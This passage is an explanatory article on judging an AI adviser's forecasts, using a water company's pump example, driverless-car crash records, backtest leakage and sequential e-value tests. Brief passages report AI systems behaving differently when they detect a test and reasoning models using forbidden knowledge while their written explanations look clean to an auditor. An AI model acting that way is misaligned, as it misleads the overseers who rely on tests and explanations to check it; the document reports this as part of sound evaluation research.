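The extremist was by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. This effect depends on how predictable the events are. When the predictable part was large enough, the perfect forecaster also did best on the extreme outcomes. Pump failures, at 1% or 4.5%, are hard to predict, so a company that judges forecasters only on the failures could rank a worse forecaster above a better one.

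Forecasters have a reason to exaggerate if they know that people will evaluate their forecasts only when a disaster happens. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that they then face no penalty for a false alarm. Lerch and colleagues describe the public attention that follows disasters. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's conviction, with a reduced sentence.

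The simplest remedy is to apply the earlier rule for choosing classes and group cases by the forecast or other facts available beforehand, not by the outcome. The company can still study every station where a failure could flood a street, as long as it includes the stations that stayed dry.

Giving disasters extra weight in the score isn't a safe compromise. Suppose the company counts each failure ten times when it averages the Brier scores. An adviser that believes a pump has a 5% chance of failure would then get its best expected score by stating

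(10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 34%

The company could instead give ten times the weight to every forecast about an important station, whether or not the station fails. That weight doesn't depend on the outcome, so the adviser still does best by reporting its actual estimate.

For forecasts of an amount, such as the cost of flood damage, Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that put the weight on levels of damage. The forecaster states, for every level z, the probability F(z) that the damage will be no higher than z. The score is

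∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

where y is the actual damage and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. This is a Brier score for each level, added up with weights w(z) that can be larger for severe damage. Cases with little damage still count, because a forecaster who predicted a catastrophe there loses points. With all the weight on the highest levels, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the overall average 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, so the extremist no longer won.

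These weighted scores remove the reward for exaggeration, but they don't solve the problem of having few disasters to score. In the researchers' first tests, they were generally no better than ordinary scores at identifying the better of two forecasters.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best-measured example of a system whose most serious errors are rare. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that such cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. By the rule of three, if human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a car would need about 300 million miles without one to show that its rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens or hundreds of years to drive that far,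 so test driving alone couldn't prove the cars safe before their release.

Waymo has since collected much of that mileage by carrying passengers. The latest peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places for 11 types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%. The paper also reports significant reductions in injuries for five other types, including crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, and no significant increase for any type.

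Waymo's website applies the published methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, though nobody has peer reviewed these newer figures. For crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, they are:

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 241 | 12 | −95% |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 | −41% |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | −100% |
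| Secondary crash | 30 | 19 | None |
| Vehicles side by side | 23 | 3 | −87% |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 | None |
| All others | 9 | 2 | −79% |

Even after 271 million miles, the record can't show whether Waymo has fewer head-on crashes of this kind than people do. Waymo had nine, which is consistent with a true average of about 4 to 17, a range that includes the 13 expected of human drivers. Whether a difference is clear depends on its size as well as the number of crashes. For side-by-side crashes, 23 were expected, compared with 30 for secondary crashes, but the drop to 3 was large enough to be clear.

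More serious crashes are rarer, so it takes more miles to measure how often they happen. Waymo had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. It counts deaths together with serious injuries, partly because a system that killed people but seldom injured them would look safe if only serious injuries were counted.

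The rule of three applies directly to the three cities where Waymo has had no crash with a serious injury or death. A clean record rules out the human rate once human drivers would have had about three such crashes:

| City | Miles (millions) | Expected at the human rate | Chance of none at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 15% |

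The record is strong evidence in Los Angeles, borderline in Austin and weak in Atlanta. Yet Waymo had already driven enough miles in Atlanta to settle questions about more common crashes. After 5.4 million miles there, it reported significant reductions of 94% in airbag crashes and 86% in injury crashes. Over that distance, a typical driver would have had only about 1.2 crashes with a serious or fatal injury.

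These comparisons depend on a fair human benchmark. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, but says on its website that the available mileage data don't let it adjust for time of day. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes two newer Waymo studies of how crash risk varies with time and location. The independent IIHS study reached the same overall conclusion but found a smaller effect. It counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

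IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. But even if intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, its cars could still crash more often overall. A water company that recorded its breakdowns but not how long its equipment ran would have the same problem.

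The water company can't arrange more emergencies the way Waymo can drive more miles, but it could share records with other companies. If 30 companies with the same adviser each had ten shutdowns a year, together they would need only one year to reach the 299 required to rule out a 1% error rate, provided that none was needless. They would all have to use the same version of the adviser and the same rule for judging a shutdown. They would also need to check that their stations were similar, because one company with unusually old equipment could have a high error rate that would be hard to see in the combined record.

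## What can stand in for outcomes that are late or missing?

Sharing records gives the water company more cases to count, but it doesn't make slow outcomes arrive sooner. If the adviser recommends a type of pump because it should last 15 years, the company has to wait 15 years to find out whether it does. By then the supplier will have replaced the adviser many times, so the company will be judging a system that nobody uses any more.

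The company could score the results that have arrived so far, but these are often not a fair sample. Suppose the adviser correctly gives each of 100 new pumps an 80% chance of lasting five years, and four pumps fail each year. After two years, the only finished cases are eight failures, because a pump can fail at any time but needs the full five years to succeed. Anyone who counted only finished cases would conclude that the adviser was always wrong.

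To avoid this, the company can ask the adviser in advance how likely a pump is to reach each stage. If the adviser gave a 92% chance of lasting two years, the company can compare that with the result for all 100 pumps, 92 of which are still running. But this early check can't reveal a fault that appears in the fourth year.

The company will often need a substitute for the final outcome, such as an early measurement, an expert's opinion or a test on past cases. None of these deserves much weight until someone has shown that it tracks the final outcome for the type of recommendation being judged.

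### Early measurements

A proxy outcome is an earlier or easier measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. The company might judge a pump repair by the pump's vibration a month later, because in its records 5% of pumps with low vibration fail within five years, compared with 25% of pumps with high vibration.

Now the adviser recommends rubber mounts for 100 pumps, half of which vibrate badly. A month later, only 20 do. Without the mounts, 15 of the 100 would have failed, and the proxy implies that only 9 will. But if the mounts merely stop the vibration from reaching the sensor, 15 will still fail:

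| Vibration after a month | Pumps | Failures the proxy implies | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 4 | 10 |
| High | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 9 | 15 |

Vibration predicted failure well before the mounts arrived, so a strong correlation isn't enough. The statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition in 1989, for medical trials. Its central part is

P(final outcome | proxy, action) = P(final outcome | proxy)

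Once we know a pump's vibration reading, knowing what the company did to the pump shouldn't change our estimate of its chance of failure. Here it does, because low-vibration pumps with mounts fail 12.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Medicine has a well-known case of this mistake. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of these drugs against a placebo. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

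The company could check its proxy, vibration, against old repairs with known five-year results. If the kinds of repair that reduced vibration most also prevented the most failures, vibration is a reasonable guide for those kinds of repair, but the company would need a new check for rubber mounts.

### Near misses and simulated emergencies

Serious accidents usually require several things to go wrong, so partial failures are much more common. Suppose a street floods only if a station's main and standby pumps both fail and the crew arrives late. Last year, main pumps failed 40 times, and the standby pump worked every time. If standby pumps fail one time in 20 and crews are late one time in 10, each near miss had a 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.5% chance of becoming a flood. The 40 near misses amount to 0.2 expected floods for the year, or one every five years at that rate, although none has happened yet.

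The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses this method for reactors. After an incident, its analysts calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. They call the incident a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. Nobody was hurt, but the commission estimated that the plant's condition had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage, thousands of times the threshold for a precursor.

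Such estimates depend on the failure rates of the safeguards and on how those failures are connected. If a power cut can stop the main and standby pumps together, multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates the chance of a flood. Near misses track accidents only when both have the same causes. An adviser that prevents most single-pump failures might do nothing about power cuts.

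The company could also simulate emergencies, giving the adviser 299 invented shutdown decisions in an afternoon. A perfect result would rule out a 1% error rate on invented decisions. To check whether the result carries over to real shutdowns, the company could also simulate ordinary repairs and compare the adviser's errors on them with those in its real record. Even a close match would leave some doubt about shutdowns, since engineers can simulate only the emergencies they have thought of. Some AI systems also behave differently when they detect a test, which a later section discusses.

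### Grades from experts and from other models

Experts can grade advice within days, but their grades may not predict results. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this with ideas for research on language models. Some ideas came from human experts and others from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had already graded the ideas on paper. The team then assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours each carrying them out, and 58 reviewers graded the finished projects without knowing who or what had produced the ideas. The average grades for effectiveness, out of 10, were:

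| Source of idea | Idea on paper | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI system | 6.00 | 4.13 |

Reviewers graded the AI's ideas clearly higher than the human ideas as proposals, but lower after the ideas had been tried. The final difference could be chance, but the AI ideas' grades fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. In most comparisons, the early grades of individual ideas correlated only weakly with their later ones. The later grades were still expert opinions, though the reviewers could now see experimental results, and a newer AI system might do better. The graders' error depended on whether an idea came from the AI or from people. This matters for a record because an organisation that used early grades to compare an AI adviser with its own staff could have been badly misled, even if the same graders were reliable on human ideas.

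Language models can grade far more advice than people can, but they may reward good writing over good decisions. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) examined AI advice on which of 800 students needed help. A rule based on the students' final results classed 70% as needing none on day 56 of the course, yet GPT-4o recommended action for 73% of all the students. A standard tool with a language model as judge favoured fluent arguments for intervening, and it ranked the competing systems differently from the rule. This is weak evidence, because Atkinson is a vendor who wrote the rule and trained the winning systems to follow it.

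Agreement between repeated gradings isn't a reliable substitute for a missing outcome. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested two families of models on altered versions of the same financial questions. Sixty percent of the wrong answers came from questions where the model was at least 80% consistent, and in 78% of those cases it gave the same wrong answer to every version. A company that trusted a grade because the model kept repeating it would have accepted most of these errors.

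### Answers that contradict each other

Some errors can be detected before any outcome arrives. If the adviser gives a pump a 4.5% chance of failing within 90 days and a 3% chance of failing within 180 days, at least one figure must be wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score. They treat the probabilities as prices for bets and calculate how much profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting the contradictions. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and separately gives its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

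V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is zero when p and q add up to 1. If the adviser gave a pump a 4.5% chance of failure and, when asked separately, a 90% chance of survival, V would be 0.012, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.01 for a violation.

Researchers applied ten consistency checks to a range of language-model forecasters and compared the results with the forecasters' accuracy, measured by Brier score. Results on some checks, such as whether conditional probabilities fitted together, had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, while results on others had almost none. So consistency can help to rank forecasters, but the water company wants to rank classes of advice from a single adviser, which is a different task. For 200 pumps, its adviser gave figures of 4.5% for failure and 95.5% for survival. These were consistent because they add up to 100%, but 7.5% of the pumps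 failed.

Consistency also becomes a worse guide to accuracy once someone has optimised for it. When Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues adjusted a forecaster to remove its contradictions, it passed the checks they had targeted but didn't become more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found a similar result when they asked a language model to reconcile related forecasts, which removed every violation of the kinds they compared but made the Brier score 4% worse. When they instead trained a model to examine the reasoning behind each forecast, the Brier score improved by 9% and most of the violations disappeared. Two sets of forecasts can therefore be almost equally consistent but differ considerably in accuracy.

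### Backtests that give away the answer

A backtest runs the adviser on past cases whose outcomes are already known. This removes the wait and uses real outcomes instead of opinions, but it is hard to ensure that the adviser hasn't had access to those outcomes.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the choice of questions can reveal answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Her death in 2022 settled the question, so a researcher could include it in a 2025 backtest. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have been settled as a "no". A model that knew the date of the test could work this out without knowing anything about her health.

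This is another form of the five-year pump problem. A question that could have stayed open past the test date enters the test only if it was resolved early, usually because something dramatic happened. Paleka and colleagues found this fault in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset and at least 10% in another. Their remedy is to include a question only if its answer would have been known by the test date, whatever that answer turned out to be.

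Writing questions after the outcomes are known creates other clues to the answers. News reports cover things that happened much more often than things that didn't, and they include details that nobody would have asked about beforehand. For example, one question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block of a Detroit street. On a dataset of questions made from news articles, simple classifiers that did no real forecasting were right more than 80% of the time.

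The water company could make the same mistakes with its own files. If it draws old cases from its current list of pumps, it will miss those it scrapped after a breakdown, and the adviser's "keep running" advice will look safer than it was. A pump's service history might also include an order for a motor placed after the failure the adviser is supposed to predict. The company needs the files as they stood on the date of the advice.

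### Leaks from search results and from memory

Many forecasting systems search the web, and researchers often try to recreate what was known at an earlier time by limiting the search to pages dated before a cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 390 questions that already had answers. Google's date filter let through at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and a page that directly revealed the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. Some websites had updated an old page without changing its date. In other cases the article was old, but a list of related stories beside it was new.

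A language model sorted the pages and gave the same grade as human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 134. The researchers measured how much the leaks helped a forecaster on 93 questions where at least one page revealed the answer. The forecaster's Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, about the same as predicting 50% every time, and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most.

Better filters remove most leaks, but not all. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, used four layers of protection, and an audit still found later information in 1.5% of the search results that got through. *OracleProto* (2026) reports a rate of 1.37% in a sample of 10,000. But a forecaster may read many results. If it reads 50 and the leaks are independent, a rate of 1.5% gives a 53% chance of at least one leak, though not every leak reveals the answer.

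The model's training data may also have included the outcome. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are only approximate. Some researchers have therefore tried instructing the model to ignore information from after a certain date. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because models can't reliably date the information they learned in training.

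*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the failure by testing nine models on 477 questions. Without instructions, the models did much better on questions from before their cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 left 52% of that gap, and asking them to write out their reasoning made little further difference. The models trained specifically to reason had a larger remaining gap than the others, even though 98.8% of their written explanations contained no forbidden information, so an auditor reading those explanations would rarely have found a problem.

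### Can anyone correct a backtest?

A small amount of remembered information can distort a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as pulling the forecast some fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining gap is 1 − w of the original, and the Brier score squares it, so the leak removes a share of the error equal to

1 − (1 − w)²

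Suppose a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome would give 30% to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.49. A vague memory of the outcome that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 65%, cuts the squared error by three-quarters, to 0.1225.

Zhang and Stadie show that the usual check for leaks, which is whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff, is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers came after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the earlier ones. These models couldn't have memorised the answers, but they knew more about the world as it was shortly before the earlier events.

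An older model can help to separate the two effects, if its training ended before any of the outcomes in the test. For example, the model under test might score 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the older model scores 0.18 and 0.21 on the same two sets. The older model's training data contained none of the answers, so its rise of 0.03 measures how much harder the later questions were. The tested model's score rose by 0.08, so leakage accounts for the other 0.05. Adding that to 0.12 gives a corrected score of 0.17 on the earlier questions. This works only if legitimate knowledge fades at a similar rate in both models. A sudden drop in accuracy exactly at the cutoff can also be a sign of leakage, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually.

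Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie tested several cutoffs and found no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged. They conclude that backtests are usable with a suitable reference of this kind, but Li and colleagues advise against testing a model on any events from before its cutoff.

Li and colleagues' 52% figure is open to Zhang and Stadie's criticism because it compares different questions from before and after the cutoffs. Their best evidence comes from testing two models on the same questions, from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training covered most or all of that period, did better, scoring 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024. The two models did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. DeepSeek might have remembered the outcomes or only the news leading up to them, but either way it used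 knowledge that the instructions had ruled out. It seems safe to conclude that instructing a model to ignore what it knows doesn't stop it from using that knowledge, but not that every backtest score is badly inflated.

The water company may be in a better position than researchers who use public events. Its maintenance files probably weren't on the web, so a general-purpose model is unlikely to have memorised them. The company should still ask the supplier whether the adviser was trained on those files and, if so, be suspicious of any backtest that uses them.

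### What live questions avoid

A live test uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so neither a search engine nor a model's memory can contain the outcome. The water company's record of its 700 "keep running" pumps is a live test because the company wrote down every probability before the 90 days began. Researchers also run live tests on public events, and a later section gives the scores.

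Live questions still have some of the other faults. A forecaster can copy the odds from a betting market, and the test then measures the market instead of the forecaster. The topics may also be unrepresentative. Paleka and colleagues note that in one breakdown of ForecastBench, a widely used live test, more than half of the 6,402 questions were about security and defence, and most of those came from a single database of armed conflicts. A good result on ForecastBench is therefore poor evidence of how well a forecaster would answer questions about pumps.

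Luck can also decide which forecaster ranks first when many questions depend on one event. If the answers to a hundred questions all depend on an election with even odds, an honest forecaster gives each a 50% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Two gamblers predict opposite results with full confidence, so one scores 0, the best possible, and the other scores 1, the worst. One of the gamblers always ranks first, although their average score is twice as bad as the honest forecaster's. Testing over several separate periods makes it harder to keep winning this way.

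### The argument over strategic advice

Advice on strategy has nearly all of these problems. If the adviser recommends merging two pumping stations, the benefits may take ten years to appear, the company will never see what would have happened without the merger, and it may face only one such choice in a decade.

Some writers think a company can still test parts of such advice. The case for the merger might rest on a 70% chance that demand stays low for two years, an 80% chance that a new pipe cuts running costs within a year, and a 90% chance that the regulator approves. The company can score each prediction long before it can judge the merger. If the predictions are independent and the plan needs all three to come true, the plan has about a 50% chance of working, so the company can also check whether the adviser's overall confidence fits the adviser's own figures.

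Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes a broader version of this. Researchers would use forecasts of one to twelve months to find out which kinds of argument tend to produce accurate answers, then look for those kinds of argument in longer-term forecasts. They could also instruct an AI to give subtly misleading advice and see whether people notice. Supporters of testing add that human strategists rarely have a scored record either, so an AI's lack of one is not a reason to prefer humans.

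Sceptics reply that the checkable parts may not be the parts that matter. The adviser could be right about demand, costs and approval and still have overlooked a cheaper option than merging. Much of the skill in strategy is choosing which questions to ask, and scoring the answers doesn't measure that. Forethought accepts that forecasts beyond a year would have to rely on human feedback because there would be no known outcomes to learn from. The research-idea experiment shows how human feedback can mislead, since experts preferred the AI's ideas before they were tried but not afterwards.

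The two sides disagree mainly about whether an adviser that forecasts the components of a decision well also recommends good decisions. The company could test this on decisions that take one or two years to show results, such as changing a supplier or reorganising the repair crews. It would score the component forecasts early and the decision at the end. If good component scores didn't go with good decisions even over one or two years, they would be a poor reason to trust the adviser about a merger. Bad component scores are easier to interpret, because a plan that depends on low demand is no longer justified once demand turns out to be high.

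## Does an old record still apply after the model or the world has changed?

The water company needs nearly two years of outcomes to test the adviser's 4.5% figure properly. In that time, the company may buy different pumps, the summers may get hotter, and the supplier may replace the model behind the adviser. Changes like these are called drift, and they make old results a worse guide to new advice.

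### Three kinds of change

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, a change in the cases a system receives, from concept drift, a change in how those cases relate to their outcomes. It treats new model versions as another source of instability.

Data drift can change the overall failure rate even if each kind of pump stays as reliable as before. In the third section, clean-water pumps failed at a rate of 1.5% and sewage pumps at 7.5%. If sewage pumps go from half of the cases to 80%, the overall rate will rise from 4.5% to 0.2 × 1.5% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 6.3%. The company can still use the old record by reweighting it to match the new mix, but only for features that it recorded.

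Reweighting doesn't help with concept drift. Suppose a manufacturer switches to cheaper steel for its bearings, and pumps with the same readings now fail more often. The old record contains no pumps with the new bearings, so the company has to wait for outcomes from those pumps.

In 2017, Sharon Davis and colleagues reported on seven models that predicted acute kidney injury in hospital patients. They built the models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models stayed about as good at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but they came to overestimate the risk. A hospital that checked only how well the models separated the two groups each year would have missed the problem. The overestimate kept growing in the models based on regression, a standard statistical method, and stayed small in the more flexible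 machine-learning models. The researchers linked the overestimates mainly to changes in how often the injury occurred.

### When the adviser itself changes

AI models change much faster than pumps or patients. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into an index of language models' capabilities. The leading model on that index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. A model takes the lead with any higher score, however small the margin, and the index covers every developer, so a supplier that stayed with one developer would switch models less often.

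Suppose the pump adviser's supplier always switched to the leading model. In seven weeks, a version would give its 4.5% estimate for about 27 pumps, of which one or two might fail. The supplier would also replace that version before any of those pumps had completed its 90 days, so each version's record would be almost useless by itself.

The company could instead keep using one version for as long as the supplier offers it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this, along with documenting every change. A company that stays with one version misses any improvements in newer ones.

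A newer version may also be no better calibrated. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten models whether each of 2,700 texts was faithful to its source, and how confident they were. With the same basic prompt, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was:

| Developer | Versions, oldest first | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 8.0%, 11.0%, 11.2%, 9.7%, 12.7% |
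| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5, 4.6 | 8.4%, 9.1%, 10.2% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 17.7%, 13.1% |

Changes of about one percentage point could be due to chance, but Google's improvement and the difference between OpenAI's oldest and newest models are probably too large for that. Accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful texts, was between 80.6% and 83.3% for all ten models, so a user who checked only accuracy would have missed the changes in calibration.

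Corrections don't always carry over to newer models either. Hsiao tried a prompt that warned the model about its past overconfidence and told it to argue both sides before answering. This cut the calibration error by 6.8 points for GPT-4.1 but only 2.2 points for GPT-5.2. It also made the older models slightly less accurate on average and the newer ones slightly more accurate.

The models in this test judged texts rather than forecasting events. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested a different skill on a much smaller scale and also found no steady improvement. Two older releases of Meta's Llama model matched the direction of the human results in 13 of 14 comparisons, while the newest matched only 10. With so few comparisons, the ranking could easily be luck, but the result doesn't support the assumption that an update will help.

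### Carrying part of a record over

Discarding the record at every update would be wasteful if the new version behaves much like the old one. The company can check whether it does by giving the new version the old cases, with the files as they stood on the date of the original advice.

*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, uses a simple measure of the difference:

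D = share of cases on which the two versions choose different actions

Suppose the new version reassesses the 200 pumps that the old version put at 4.5% last year. It gives 180 of them the same figure and raises the other 20 to 10%, which is above the 5% threshold, so it recommends repairing those 20. D is 20/200, or 10%. A high D isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may be correcting mistakes. D can also be low even though the estimates have changed, since a version that still recommends "keep running" might have moved its estimate from 1% to 4.5%. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the answers as well.

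The company can do that because it left all 200 pumps running and knows which ones failed. Suppose 4 of the 20 pumps that moved to 10% had failed, along with 11 of the other 180. The new version has found a riskier group, but its figures add up to 20 × 0.10 + 180 × 0.045 = 10.1 expected failures, and there were 15. It still underestimates failures almost as much as the old version did, so the company has good reason to keep distrusting the 4.5% figure, even though nobody has yet tested the new version's advice on new pumps.

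As with any backtest, this works only if the new version wasn't trained on the outcomes. Even then, versions that agree on a few cases may disagree on many others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone who reports no change in a model's behavior should state how large a change the test could have missed. By the calculation in the fifth section, two versions that agree on all of last year's ten shutdowns might still disagree on up to 25.9% of future ones.

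*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a signal that would show which individual answers an update makes worse, but found none that worked for all the models and tasks it tested.

If the versions agree on most cases, the company can give the old outcomes partial weight. Suppose the new version has used the 4.5% figure for 50 pumps, and 2 have failed. That is a rate of 4%, but a standard 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 14%. If the company counts each of the 200 old outcomes as half an outcome, the estimate becomes

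(0.5 × 15 + 2) / (0.5 × 200 + 50) = 6.3%

The weight of one half is a judgement, like the weight in partial pooling. The company should set the weight before seeing the new results, and lower it for kinds of advice on which the two versions often disagree.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

A company worried about drift will want to check its record often, but the error rates of ordinary statistical tests are valid only for a single check on a date fixed in advance.

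Even if the adviser is sound, its observed failure rate will vary above and below the stated one as outcomes arrive. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm on any given date, but the overall chance is higher for a company that tests every month and stops at the first alarm. In 1969, the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated that, for a standard test of an average, ten evenly spaced looks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 19%, and a hundred raise it to 37%. Ten tests on separate classes would raise it further, to 40%, because repeated looks reuse most of the data from the previous look. The chance keeps rising with each look, and someone who kept looking forever would eventually get a false alarm.

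Waiting until the planned date to run a test can also hide a bias. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year. If she notices a strong bias after six months, an ordinary test wouldn't be valid then, because she decided to run it after seeing the data. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year, and the two errors may cancel out in the final test.

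### Betting against the adviser

An e-value is a measure of evidence that stays valid no matter how often anyone checks the data. The easiest way to think of it is as the money a sceptic wins by betting against the adviser.

The sceptic starts with £1 and stakes all of it on each pump in turn. The adviser says that the pump has a 4.5% chance of failing, and the sceptic bets that the chance is really 7.5%. After each outcome, the sceptic's money is multiplied by the probability that the sceptic gave to that outcome, divided by the probability that the adviser gave it:

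- if the pump fails, 0.075 / 0.045 = 1.667
- if the pump survives, 0.925 / 0.955 = 0.9686

If the adviser is right, the average multiplier is

0.045 × 1.667 + 0.955 × 0.9686 = 1

so the bets are fair, and the sceptic can't expect to make money by any rule for when to stop. This is what makes the sum an e-value: it is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

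Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often a sound adviser will look guilty. Suppose the sceptic plans to stop on reaching £20. If this happened more than 5% of the time, the sceptic's average final sum would be more than 0.05 × £20 = £1, since the sceptic can't end up with less than nothing. But fair bets that start with £1 can't average more than £1. The chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 5%. In general, for any α,

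P(the e-value ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The company can check the sum after every pump and raise the alarm as soon as it reaches 20.

Last year's 15 failures and 185 survivals give

1.667^15 × 0.9686^185 ≈ 5.8

which is well short of 20. Yet the single fixed test put the chance of 15 or more failures at about 4%, just inside the 5% limit. The results differ because the fixed test gets its 5% error rate from one look at 200 pumps, while the e-value spreads the same 5% over every look the company might ever take. After 200 pumps, the sum would reach 20 only with 18 failures.

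Early failures can trigger an earlier alarm. If 12 of the 15 failures had been among the first 100 pumps, the sum would have been about 28 after those 100. The company could have raised the alarm then, even though the sum would have fallen back to 5.8 by the end of the year.

If the true rate is 7.5%, the logarithm of the sum grows on average by

0.075 × ln(1.667) + 0.925 × ln(0.9686) = 0.0088

per pump. Reaching 20 requires a total growth of ln(20), or 3.0, so it takes about 340 recommendations on average. The real average is slightly higher, because the last failure usually carries the sum past 20 rather than exactly to it. This is close to the 350 outcomes that the fixed test needs for an 80% chance of detection, but a sequential test can finish much sooner if the adviser is badly wrong. At a true rate of 15%, it would take little more than 60 pumps.

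The sceptic has to choose the 7.5% before seeing the outcomes. If a company chose it because last year's rate was 7.5%, it would have to start betting with this year's pumps. The choice also determines which errors the test can detect. This bet gains money in the long run only if the true rate is above about 5.9%, so the sum would usually shrink if the true rate were 5.5%, or if the adviser were overestimating the risk. A low e-value is therefore not evidence that the adviser is well calibrated.

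### What sequential tests have found

Arnold and colleagues had the sceptic base each bet on the errors seen so far. They applied this to forecasts of temperature, wind and rain at 22 German weather stations over about five years from 2009. Each forecast gave probabilities for the whole range of possible values. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. The sceptic bets that the outcomes will be less evenly spread.

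Over the full period, the outcomes of the one-day wind forecasts at Schwerin were spread almost evenly, and the final e-value was close to zero. But at the end of 2011 the e-value had been above 10 million. The forecasts had been biased in one direction until then and in the other direction afterwards, so the errors cancelled out in the overall figures. By Ville's inequality, a calibrated forecaster would have at most a one in 10 million chance of ever reaching such a value. The researchers tested 198 combinations of station, variable and horizon, but if all the forecasts were calibrated, the chance of any of them reaching it would still be at most about one in 50,000.

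The e-value can also show which cases to look at. For one-day temperature forecasts on the island of Helgoland, it tended to rise in the first half of each year but not in the second. The forecasts were too low from January to June and fairly well calibrated from July to December. It would be sensible to divide that record into classes by season.

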